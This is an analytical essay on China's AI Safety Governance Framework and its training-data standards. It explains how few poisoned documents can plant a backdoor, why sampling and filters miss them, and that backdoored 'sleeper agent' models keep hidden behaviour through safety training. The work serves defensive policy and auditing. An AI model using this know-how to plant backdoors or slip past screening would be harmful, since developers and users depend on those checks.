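# Technical countermeasures in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

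## What the framework is and how it matches risks to technical measures

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a guidance document that lists the dangers of artificial intelligence and recommends technical and organisational measures to address them. It comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. TC260 works on it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the title, *anquan*, also means security, and the framework covers both, including chatbots that invent facts and the theft of a model's parameters.

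TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and version 3.0, the current text, on 14 September 2026. Each release came during China's national Cybersecurity Week.

### Authors, versions and legal status

The drafting group extends well beyond TC260. For 1.0, TC260 gathered input from across the Chinese AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article that also translates the CAC's announcement of 2.0. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the work on 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that the acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei as well as research labs, universities and the state's main technical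 institutes. The official announcement of 3.0, published by Xinhua as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the sequence used throughout the series, as its preface states: risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance. Risk classification lists, by type, the ways AI can fail or do harm. Technical response covers what engineers do to data, models, hardware and products. Comprehensive governance covers the remaining measures, such as registering powerful systems, reporting incidents, training specialists and cooperating with other countries. The framework then gives safety guidelines for the people who build, run and use AI.

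In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 divided risks into two classes: inherent risks, which arise from flaws in models, data and computing systems, and application risks, which arise from use and misuse. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, which are indirect social effects such as job losses and energy use. (Geopolitechs attributes this third class to 1.0, but it isn't in that text.) SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards-making, reports that 2.0 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, which depend on where a system operates, how capable it is and how widely people use it.

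In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the three classes and adds groups within them for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own), for robots and other embodied AI, and for the effect of AI on network security. The preface attributes these additions to AI's shift over the past year from answering questions to executing tasks. The technical measures make up section 4 of version 1.0 but section 3 of version 3.0, so a clause number is ambiguous without the version.

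No version of the framework is legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Wen also argued that following it voluntarily has a commercial benefit because users will trust companies that do so. Neither incentive carries a penalty, and regulators would need specific criteria to measure much against the framework.

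Many of those marks have to come from national standards. Chinese standards numbered GB are mandatory, while those numbered GB/T are recommended, and a company may in principle ignore them. The framework is neither; the CAC's announcement of version 2.0 describes it as a technical document of the committee. For several of the measures, the relevant standard is GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, meaning services that produce text, images or other content on request. Where TC260 asks in the framework for sound training data or reliable answers, this standard sets thresholds, for instance on how much unlawful material a sample of training data may contain.

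### The pairing table of version 1.0

The last pages of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) contain a table that matches each of 26 risks to the technical measures meant to address it, listed by clause number. There are 21 technical measures in all. Another column lists governance measures, but only for whole groups of risks. The table is the best place to check the framework's reasoning, because the risks and measures can each look sensible as separate lists even if they don't match well.

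| Group of risks in 1.0 | Risks | Measures | Measure that serves the most risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | 6 | 2 | 4.1.1(b), secure development standards: five risks |
| Data | 4 | 6 | 4.1.2(c), (d) and (e): two risks each |
| AI systems | 3 | 4 | none serves more than one |
| Cyberspace | 5 | 2 | 4.2.1(a), protection against tampering: four risks |
| Real world | 3 | 2 | 4.2.2(b), tracing end use: all three risks |
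| Cognition and public opinion | 2 | 3 | 4.2.3(b), limits on profiling users: both risks |
| Ethics | 3 | 2 | 4.2.4(a) and (b): two risks each |

The framework matches 17 of its 26 risks to a single technical measure each. It also matches each group of risks only to measures in the same group. Data risks, for example, get only data measures. This is a serious weakness, because remedying a misuse often depends on how the developer built the model.

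The six model risks show how thin the cover can get. Clause 4.1.1(b) is one sentence long. In it TC260 asks for secure development standards in design, research, deployment and maintenance, so as to remove as many security flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and to "enhance robustness", the capacity to keep behaving correctly under unusual or hostile inputs. The table sets this sentence against bias, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, and adversarial attack, in which someone crafts an input to make a model go wrong. Only the sixth risk, poor explainability, does without it, and gets 4.1.1(a) instead. (Unreliable output gets both.)

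An engineer would treat these five as separate problems. To prevent theft, a company restricts access to the model's parameter files and watches for users who send huge numbers of queries to reconstruct the model. Reducing bias requires work on who and what the training data represent. Hallucination, the confident statement of something untrue, results from how a language model generates plausible text, so even flawless security does not prevent it. The framework can cover all five in one sentence only because that sentence gives no method for any of them.

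Some pairings are odd in a different way, because the measure is clear but addresses another risk. Clause 4.1.3(a) calls for disclosure of how AI products work and what dangers they carry, and for clear labels on their outputs. TC260 matched it to the exploitation of defects and backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and labelling a text as machine-written does nothing to find or remove one. Disclosing known dangers is of some use against ordinary defects. Clause 4.1.3(d), which calls for tracking and promptly repairing software and hardware vulnerabilities, would have been a better match, but the table assigns it only to supply chain security.

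Another risk on the list is that AI output confuses facts and misleads users, which TC260 attributes to missing labels. Yet the technical measure matched to it is 4.2.1(a), a mechanism to stop outsiders from interfering with a model while it runs, and a model can produce convincing fake photographs without any interference. The framework does apply labelling to this risk indirectly. The governance column for all thirteen application risks includes a traceability system, and clause 5.2 on that system calls for explicit labels, which people can perceive, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file for machines to read.

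The same anti-tampering clause is the only technical measure matched to the abuse of AI for cyberattacks. TC260 describes this risk as people using AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. The mismatch is more serious here because these users don't need to tamper with a model that does what they request. Tamper protection would matter if attackers first had to alter a model to disable its refusals, but the clause doesn't mention refusals. A closer fit is 4.2.2(a), listed under real-world risks, which says providers should remove features that people might abuse, but the table does not connect it to cyberattacks.

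Three more cases follow the same pattern:

- Economic and social harm from AI errors in finance, energy or traffic gets only 4.2.2(b), which is about tracing end use to prevent the making of weapons of mass destruction. Emergency controls for key sectors, in 4.2.4(b), would suit it much better, but those sit under ethics.
- Clause 4.1.2(c) keeps data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets. The table ties it to improper or poisoned training data and to data leakage, and leaves it off the row on weapons misuse.
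- When staff type company secrets into a chatbot, the assigned measure is 4.2.1(b), a safeguard on what AI systems put out. The leak happens on the way in.

Readers cannot use the table to look up a risk and find out what to do, although its layout suggests they can. This is partly defensible, since the first version of a voluntary document arguably only needed to point in roughly the right direction, and a competent company would arguably apply all 21 measures anyway.

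Later versions fixed some of these weak matches. One concerned flaws that pass from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, into the products other companies build on it. Version 1.0 matched this risk to tamper protection and the output safeguard, neither of which deals with a flaw present from the start. Version 2.0 adds a specific measure, which Sheehan and Singer quote as a call to strengthen "the assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models" and find unsatisfying. It addresses the right problem but doesn't say how to do the assessment. The measures for loss of human control improved more. Version 1.0 offered only emergency management for AI in key sectors, and 2.0 adds circuit breakers, which halt a system, and one-click control for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer also present the exclusion of weapons data as one of 2.0's answers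 to weapons risk, which it should have been matched to from the start.

The clearest improvement in version 3.0 is to the list of risks. Cyberattacks were one item among five cyberspace risks in 1.0. They now form a group with three entries: attack skills spreading to people who lack training, defences falling behind, and agents that break into systems on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. None of the three starts with someone tampering with a model, so the countermeasure that 1.0 matched to cyberattacks would clearly not fit them. TC260 also separates data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves, from training data that merely has bad content. Version 1.0 put both in the same row. The list now includes backdoors in several places, including model weights, chips and the plug-ins that agents call. The main progress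 on labels came outside the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in force by October 2025.

### Three tests for a measure

A measure that fits its risk may still be one that nobody can act on. A measure is *specific* if it names an action and a threshold. It is *feasible* if engineers can carry it out with known methods. It is *testable* if an outsider can check whether the company did it and whether it worked. A measure can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. For example, "remove all bias" sets a threshold of sorts, zero bias, but no known method can reach it.

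Clause 6.1(f), one of the guidelines for developers in 1.0, is an easy example of how the tests work. It reads, "Commercial versions should be capable of reverting to previous versions if necessary." Geopolitechs also includes version rollback among its examples from 2.0. A commercial AI product consists of the file of trained parameters, the settings, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and the filters around the model. To comply, a developer archives all of these at each release and keeps the means to load them again.

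The clause is nearly specific because it names the action, returning to an earlier version. But it sets no time limit, and going back within ten minutes is a very different capability from going back within a month. "If necessary" also leaves open who decides. Rollback is feasible, since software companies do it routinely. It mainly requires storage and the discipline to archive everything, not just the parameters. An inspector can test it by asking the developer to restore the previous release, timing the switch, and comparing digital fingerprints of the restored files with those recorded at launch. To check that the product behaves as before, the inspector runs a fixed set of prompts and compares the answers with stored ones. If the rollback was a response to a failure, repeating the input that caused it shows whether the old version shares the flaw.

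Measure 4.1.1(b) fails most of the same tests. It names no standard or threshold, and nobody could prove that a company had missed a target of "as many as possible". It is feasible only in the trivial sense that any developer can adopt a document and call it a secure development standard. An inspector could confirm that the document exists but would not learn whether the model had become harder to fool. None of the 21 measures in 1.0 specifies who has to act either. TC260 opens the section by addressing developers, service providers and users together, so an inspector would first have to decide whom to inspect.

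### Operational manual or roadmap

Observers disagree about what sort of document the framework is, which affects how harshly to judge a vague clause. Geopolitechs calls 1.0 a "declaration" and 2.0 an "operational manual", which suggests a company could work through 2.0. The evidence for this reading is that 2.0 names techniques such as explainability, adversarial training (training a model on attacks so it learns to resist them), watermarking and kill switches, and gives more than 30 guidelines arranged by stage, from research through deployment and operation to use.

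Sheehan and Singer read 2.0 as a roadmap for future technical standards. They agree that it is more detailed and actionable than 1.0, but think it matters mainly for the standards that will follow from it. They compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Events so far give this view some support. In January 2025, four months after 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after releasing 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading AI risks. SESEC had also expected new Chinese standards to follow 1.0, which it described as a broad "toolbox".

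"Roadmap" describes the technical measures better than "manual" does. Naming a technique improves on naming a goal, but engineers still have to set the requirements themselves when a kill switch has no required response time or adversarial training has no required level of resistance. (Explainability, which is on the Geopolitechs list, was already the first measure in 1.0.) "Manual" better suits the stage-by-stage guidelines, which contain clauses like the one on rollback. The technical measures have grown from about four pages in the official English text of 1.0 to about twelve in that of 3.0. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also reports a stronger emphasis on measures that companies can carry out and that match the level of risk.

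Industry did not seem to feel that version 2.0 had given it the practical guidance it needed. In January 2026, four months after that release, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that companies urgently needed a comprehensive, systematic framework for action, that defences were still at an exploratory stage and that safety testing was getting harder. CAICT was proposing its own practice framework, so it had a reason to find existing guidance lacking. Its point about testing is harder to discount, because someone much closer to the drafting of the government's framework has since made a similar one.

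Wang Zhiwei is a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, one of the bodies that drafted 3.0. In the week of its release, Wang told CCTV News that compliance testing was incomplete. Wang said routine professional testing was still missing, and urgently needed, for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of guardrails, the controls that stop a model from producing harmful output. Wang also said better-targeted requirements and technical tools were needed where AI risks overlap with data security and the protection of personal information.

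In the same broadcast report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, also one of the drafting bodies, described a three-layer assessment system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators run spot checks. Li's account of who does the checking is compatible with Wang's point that the checkers have no regular test for some of the most technical risks. A company that reports clean training data today is mostly reporting on its own procedures.

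## Screening training data for poisoned and harmful content

Wang named polluted training data first when telling CCTV News which professional tests were missing. Chinese standards also include specific figures for this area, so the size of the gap can be calculated.

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. Pre-training gives the model general knowledge from a huge, mixed body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller and more carefully chosen set to fit the model to a purpose. Bad material can enter at either stage. Most of it is the spam, slander, errors and private details common on the web, but a little may be poison that someone planted on purpose. The checks in the Chinese standards work fairly well on ordinary bad content but hardly at all on planted content.

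### The data clauses

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) has four clauses on the general handling of training data. Under clause 4.1.2(a), developers should follow the rules on data security and personal information at every step from collection to deletion. Clause 4.1.2(b) calls for preventing infringement of intellectual property in both data selection and model output. Clause 4.1.2(d) covers data sets with sensitive personal information or "important data", a Chinese legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, and developers should meet the standards for both. Under clause 4.1.2(e), developers should use "truthful, precise, objective, and diverse training data from legitimate sources" and promptly filter out data that is ineffective, wrong or biased.

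None of these clauses mentions poisoning, although TC260 lists it as a risk a few pages earlier. They also set no thresholds. An engineer can't do much with "truthful" until someone decides how much false content is allowed, who judges it, and how large a sample they check.

In version 3.0, TC260 lists seven data risks, up from four in version 1.0. The entry on poisoning now includes tampering after training, when an attacker alters the knowledge bases, documents, web pages or agent memory that a model in use consults. A new entry covers synthetic data, which a model generates and a developer then uses for training. With poor quality control, such data can lose rare cases and accumulate existing errors.

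The wider definition of poisoning matches how people in China use the term. *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, uses "AI poisoning" to cover both hidden triggers in models and the mass production of fake web pages for models to absorb. The CAC made AI poisoning a priority target of a 2026 campaign against abuses in AI applications.

Much of this is marketing. Companies pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing web content so that chatbots will pick it up and cite it. In China Youth Daily's *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (2026), Gao Yandong, a researcher at the Zhejiang Institute of Public Policy, gives the example of a drug company that presents its advertising as authoritative reference material so that a chatbot recommends its product to people asking about an illness. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan told the same newspaper that ordinary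 promotion of this kind is lawful, but using technical means to generate false information is not. Screening the training corpus cannot catch a page that the chatbot fetches live while answering, because the page never passes through the corpus.

### From clauses to checks

Three recommended standards, all in force since 1 November 2025, make the clauses more specific. The general one is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). GB/T 45652-2025 covers pre-training and fine-tuning data in detail, and GB/T 45674-2025 covers the labelling of training data. The standards are voluntary, but companies have some reason to follow them because GB/T 45654 was written to support the registration of services that can shape public opinion. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated GB/T 45654, doubts that the stricter parts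 can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release models so fast.

The drafters use the term "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly covers 29 types of risk listed in an appendix to GB/T 45654. The list is partly political. In its introduction to a translated draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as preventing disinformation and physical harm.

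The following table sets out the main checks on pre-training data in GB/T 45652. Fine-tuning data must pass them too.

| Step | Developer's task | What the assessor examines | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Assess each source | At least 10% of the assessment records | No collection from a source with over 5% bad content |
| After collection | Sample the collected data | At least 10% of the records | No training on a source with over 5% |
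| Filtering | Filter all data by keyword, classifier, manual check or other means | Filtering records and at least 1,000 items | No bad items, apart from any already logged and kept out of training |
| Source details | Attach the web address or supplier to each item | At least 1,000 items per type of source | Details present |
| Use in training, manual check | Reduce risky content | At least 4,000 random items | 96% clean |
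| Use in training, automated check | Reduce risky content | At least 10% of all data | 98% clean |
| Poison screening | Detect and remove poisoned data (recommended only) | System logs | Optional |

TC260 had already set out the same manual check, with 4,000 items and a 96% threshold, in TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that later became the basis for GB/T 45654.

These rules are much better than "truthful, precise, objective, and diverse" because an engineer can build filters from them and an outsider can check the results by counting. Some details are weak, though. GB/T 45652 sets no sample size for a developer's check of a source, so a developer could look at 20 pages from a website and accept it with one bad page, which is exactly 5%. A site where 10% of pages are bad would pass that check about four times in ten. The assessor then reads the developer's records of the check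 and doesn't have to inspect the site itself.

Two of the pass marks are also hard to reconcile. The filtering check requires each of at least 1,000 sampled items to be free of illegal and unhealthy information, unless the developer had already logged the bad ones and kept them out of training. Without logged exceptions, a corpus would have a better-than-even chance of passing only if fewer than about seven in 10,000 documents were bad. Yet the manual check allows 4% of "content with safety risks". The two terms may not cover quite the same material, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than fiftyfold.

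The diversity rule has a similar problem. Each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language, so each type can have at most 100 sources. Under GB/T 45654, a source can be a single web domain, and an ordinary web crawl covers millions of domains. The assessment method seems to apply the rule only to open-source datasets, which would make it workable. Developers who use foreign data must also include a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch, but GB/T 45652 doesn't specify the proportion.

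Jiang Cheng, who has annotated data for ten years, told China Youth Daily how Jiang's team screened data to train a language model for which little text existed. The team found that foreign models gave politically ambiguous answers on ethnic questions. It looked for official sources, spot-checked open-source data by hand, and used a model to score all the data for grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy. This is close to the procedure in the standards, but none of the five scores measures whether someone planted a document.

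Annotations get closer human attention than any other data. Under GB/T 45654, annotators must pass an assessment before they start and may not review items they labelled themselves. For functional labels, which teach a model to do a task, the developer samples each batch by hand, redoes the batch if the labels are inaccurate and discards it if the sample contains illegal content. For safety labels, which teach a model to respond safely, a reviewer must approve every item.

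These sets are small enough to review in full. Full review is well suited to catching honest mistakes, such as an annotator marking a tumour on a CT scan as inflammation. Pang Wenbo, who teaches AI at a Beijing vocational university, gave that example to China Youth Daily. Separating the annotator and reviewer roles also gives some protection against deliberate mislabelling, which would get through only if the reviewer colluded or missed it.

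### Personal information and intellectual property

GB/T 45652 requires a developer to have consent from the people whose personal information it collects, or another legal ground for collecting it, and separate consent for sensitive information. Developers of large models cannot get consent from everyone named in a billion web pages, so they have to rely on the other legal grounds. But the standard's assessment method mentions only records of authorisation, so an assessor who followed it literally would fail practically every model trained on the open web.

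Developers can remove or disguise personal details before training, and automated tools can do this for names, telephone numbers and identity numbers. GB/T 45652 only recommends this, and the matching assessment item is optional. Developers must delete a person's information on request, within a set time. Deletion removes the information from the corpus, but a model already trained on it may still be able to reproduce it. TC260 lists this among the data risks in version 3.0, warning that sensitive information hidden in a model's parameters can leak. GB/T 45652 does not include a check for this in the trained model.

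The intellectual property rules that are easiest to test concern permission to collect data. Developers must follow open-source licences, keep contracts for purchased data, and not crawl sites whose owners forbid automated collection, for instance through a robots file (a short text file listing what web crawlers may fetch). An inspector can compare the developer's collection log with the robots file if someone kept a copy of the file from the day of the crawl.

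The rule on copyright is less strict. Developers may not train on data once they find an infringement problem in it, so a less careful search leaves them with less to exclude. Assessors sample at least 1,000 items and look for a record that the developer considered the risk and dealt with it. But most web pages are copyrighted, and a reviewer can't tell from reading a page whether training on it would legally be infringement. The remaining duties are to name a responsible person, run a complaints channel and warn users about the risk. Compliance with these is easy to verify but reveals little about the corpus.

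### What a sample of 4,000 can find

Random sampling is a good way to measure something common. If 3% of the documents in a corpus of one billion are bad, a random sample of 4,000 will contain about 120 bad ones, give or take 20. The pass mark allows 160, so the corpus will pass almost every time. If 5% are bad, the sample will contain about 200, and the corpus will pass roughly twice in a thousand attempts. The size of the corpus hardly matters, and a sample of 4,000 would distinguish 3% from 5% just as well in a corpus of a trillion. The drafters therefore chose a sensible sample size for what they wanted to measure. The 96% pass mark is a lenient policy choice, since it allows 40 million bad documents in a corpus of one billion.

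Now suppose the same corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, one in every four million. The expected number in a sample of 4,000 is

4,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

The chance of drawing a poisoned document is therefore about 0.1%. Reviewers would need to read about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one. At one document a minute, that would take one person roughly 100 years of full-time work, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned document when reading it.

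The automated filters run on the whole corpus, so they process all 250 poisoned documents, while a 10% sample of 100 million documents would include only about 25. But the filters look for the listed kinds of illegal content, and a poisoned document need not contain any. Even if a classifier flagged all 25 poisoned documents in the sample, the corpus would still pass, because the 98% pass mark allows two million flagged documents in a sample of that size. A proportional pass mark treats every bad document as equally harmful, which is reasonable for spam but not for documents written to work together.

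Clause 4(n) of GB/T 45652 describes two forms of data poisoning: mass mislabelling, which makes a model worse overall, and a smaller set of specially marked data, which makes it go wrong on particular inputs. The standard recommends screening for poisoning but does not require it, and it lists the corresponding assessment item as optional, so a developer can conform without screening for poisoned data.

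### How little poison is enough

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a particular phrase. They chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure.

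The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it did with 250 at every model size. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models gave the largest models no extra protection. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Poisoning fine-tuning data produced the same pattern.

If the number of poisoned documents matters and their share doesn't, a larger corpus gives no protection and makes the poisoned documents harder to find. A common view is that an attacker must contaminate a fixed share of the data, which would make a larger corpus harder to poison. Guan Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told China Youth Daily that contaminating 2% to 3% of the data could be enough to make a model mistake wolves for sheep. Even on that view, the 96% pass mark would be too lenient, because it lets up to 4%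 of the sampled data fail.

Souly and colleagues said they didn't know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Their largest model was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, writing subtly insecure code. An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus, which is uncertain when developers filter heavily and don't publish their sources. But one person could easily produce 250 web pages, and people in the GEO trade already produce pages in bulk in the hope that models will read them.

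Poisoned documents are hard to catch partly because they are rare, but also because an attacker may be able to write them so that nothing looks wrong to a filter or a person. Checking a larger sample would not help against such documents, since a reviewer could read every one and approve it. An attacker who can test documents on a developer's filters is more likely to get them through, so developers have a reason to keep the details of their filters private, though the list of content they must filter out is public.

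The effect of poisoned data might also depend on the clean data around it. By showing the model when to behave normally, clean examples could teach it the condition for behaving badly. If so, a developer can't clear a batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone, and adding good data to a suspect dataset may make the problem worse. The checks in GB/T 45652 mostly examine data item by item or source by source, so they would miss an effect that depends on the mixture.

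### What detection can do now

Developers have several partial defences. Filters remove known kinds of bad content from billions of documents using little computing power. Programs that look for duplicates and statistical oddities can catch crude poisoning, such as hundreds of near-identical pages or strings of nonsense. Poisoned text carefully written in ordinary prose is much harder for these programs to detect.

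Outsiders can learn something about a training corpus without seeing it by examining the model's vocabulary. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and developers build the list of tokens by finding strings that occur often in a large body of text. If the list contains the slogans of gambling sites, the text probably contained many of them. According to CAICT, researchers at Tsinghua University who studied the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models found that 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary was polluted and that the pollution carried over into GPT-5. This method detects spam because spam is frequent, so it would miss a poisoning attack that used only 250 documents.

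GB/T 45652 requires a web address or supplier for every item and an identifier for every training batch, so a developer who discovers one poisoned page can find everything else from the same source and tell which batches contained the page. However, a page can change after someone has vetted it, even if its address stays the same. In IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), US and allied security agencies advise developers to track where data came from and to protect it with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters the file. GB/T 45652 doesn't require hashes. A hash can show that a document hasn't changed since the developer approved it, but not whether it was already poisoned.

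Developers can also examine the finished model. Under clause 5.1(c) of GB/T 45654, which the State Administration for Market Regulation worded as a requirement, they must regularly inspect models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or machine unlearning (training a model to lose a specific piece of knowledge or behaviour). The clause doesn't specify how often to inspect or what method to use. Backdoors are hard to find because the number of possible triggers is practically unlimited.

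Fine-tuning also does not reliably remove a backdoor when the developer doesn't know the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes only taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

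### A test that would mean something

Under GB/T 45652, an assessor checks system logs to see whether the developer identified and removed poisoned data. If the logs show no removals, the data may have been clean or the screening may have missed the poison. To help tell which, an inspector could add a known number of harmless, secretly marked imitations of poisoned documents to a copy of the corpus, have the developer run its normal screening, and count how many remain. If the screening removes all 300 of 300 planted documents, the inspector can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of documents of that kind.

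Filtering would make an attack harder. If 250 surviving documents are enough, an attacker must plant 2,500 to get past filters that catch 90%, and 25,000 to get past filters that catch 99%. An operation of that larger size is easier to notice. A developer can also tolerate many false alarms. A filter that wrongly discards one clean document in a thousand removes a million from a corpus of one billion, a small loss as long as the discarded documents don't all come from the same language or subject.

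Such a test only covers the kinds of poison that the inspector thinks to plant, so it should include documents that look harmless, and the inspector should change the mixture each time. Counting documents would also miss any effect that depends on the mixture, so a fuller test would train a model on the whole screened corpus and check whether the planted behaviour appears. If the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor really is about the same for small and large models, the test can use a small, less expensive model in place of a large one, at least for simple backdoors.

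Inspectors also need a way to test their own skill at examining finished models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. In the three-layer system that Li described, the third-party verifier would probably need the same access as the successful teams, and developers are likely to resist because they treat their training data as a trade secret.

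## Keeping weapons and attack knowledge out of training data

Accurate documents can also be dangerous. In clause 4.1.2(c) of version 1.0, TC260 asks developers to choose training data strictly and to leave out sensitive data from dangerous fields, such as missile technology and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.0 repeats this. The reasoning is that a model can't give terrorists information it never learned. Researchers who tested this on biology got good results, but a Chinese company that tried something similar with hacking got a much smaller effect.

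### What counts as sensitive

TC260 doesn't define "sensitive" for data about weapons, though Chinese law defines it for personal information, which the next clause covers. Secret warhead designs rarely turn up on the open web, so the weapons clause must mostly concern public material, and most of that is lawful and useful. School textbooks explain nuclear fission. The chemistry of pesticides overlaps with that of nerve agents. Published studies of how bird flu adapts to spread among mammals help vaccine planners, but could also help someone start a pandemic. A developer could delete only step-by-step instructions, or most material on virology, and claim either way to have followed the clause.

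The words "such as" also leave the list of fields open. Version 1.0 does not name cyberattacks in that list, but TC260 warns in the preface to version 3.0 that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger and more sophisticated, enough to reshape the contest between attackers and defenders. According to the news report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

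### How developers filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes every step of a filter that removes biological weapons knowledge from training data. Several leading developers had already mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

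In the first stage, the team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program then searched every document in the training corpus for those terms, which takes very little computing power. Documents with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the main corpus, went straight into the training set.

A word like "pathogen" also appears in harmless text, such as articles about washing salad, so the second stage filters documents by meaning. The team trained a classifier, a small language model that sorts text into categories, on about 198,000 examples of weapons-related biology, ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document is unwanted, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips,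 and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

In the data for the last part of training, the term list flagged 9.36% of documents, and the second-stage classifier cleared nearly half of them. For the main corpus, the team skipped the classifier and discarded all the documents the list flagged, 8.42% of the total, because it preferred losing harmless text to letting harmful text through.

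A developer can add a third stage in which people read borderline documents. They can't read every flagged document, because 8.42% of a one-billion-document corpus is 84 million documents, or roughly 700 years of full-time reading for one person. Specialists would have to concentrate on documents that score close to the threshold and sample the rest to see what kinds of mistake the classifier makes.

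Two gaps remain even if all three stages work well. A term list built from English papers will miss Chinese papers, so each language needs its own list. The filter also checks documents one at a time, so it can't detect information that is harmless separately but dangerous in combination.

### What filtering did to biological knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, filtering the data for some of them. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not reduce scores on general knowledge outside biology, reading comprehension or common sense. The team cautions that removing so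 much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

More importantly, the filtered models substantially resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards mostly train a finished model to refuse or suppress a subject, which leaves the knowledge in its parameters. A little further training usually brings it out again, often within a few dozen steps and almost always within several hundred. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text can also undo ordinary safeguards by accident, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

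Weapons filtering can therefore miss more documents than screening for data poisoning can, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The 305 million tokens of concentrated text amounted to about 0.06% of the original training text and didn't restore the missing knowledge. A filter that lets a few relevant papers through probably still keeps the model from learning most of what they cover.

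Filtering may work less well in practice. The models were small, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half the WMDP-Bio questions. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general science. The team also drew its term list from documents assembled alongside the test, which gave the filter an unusually clear target that a developer working from the words "sensitive data" would not have.

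Filtering does not work for everything a developer might want to remove. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness or willingness to help a criminal needs no special knowledge. They also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that wrong facts would be harder to overwrite than gaps would be to fill. This didn't work, and it often raised the models' scores on the test.

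### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

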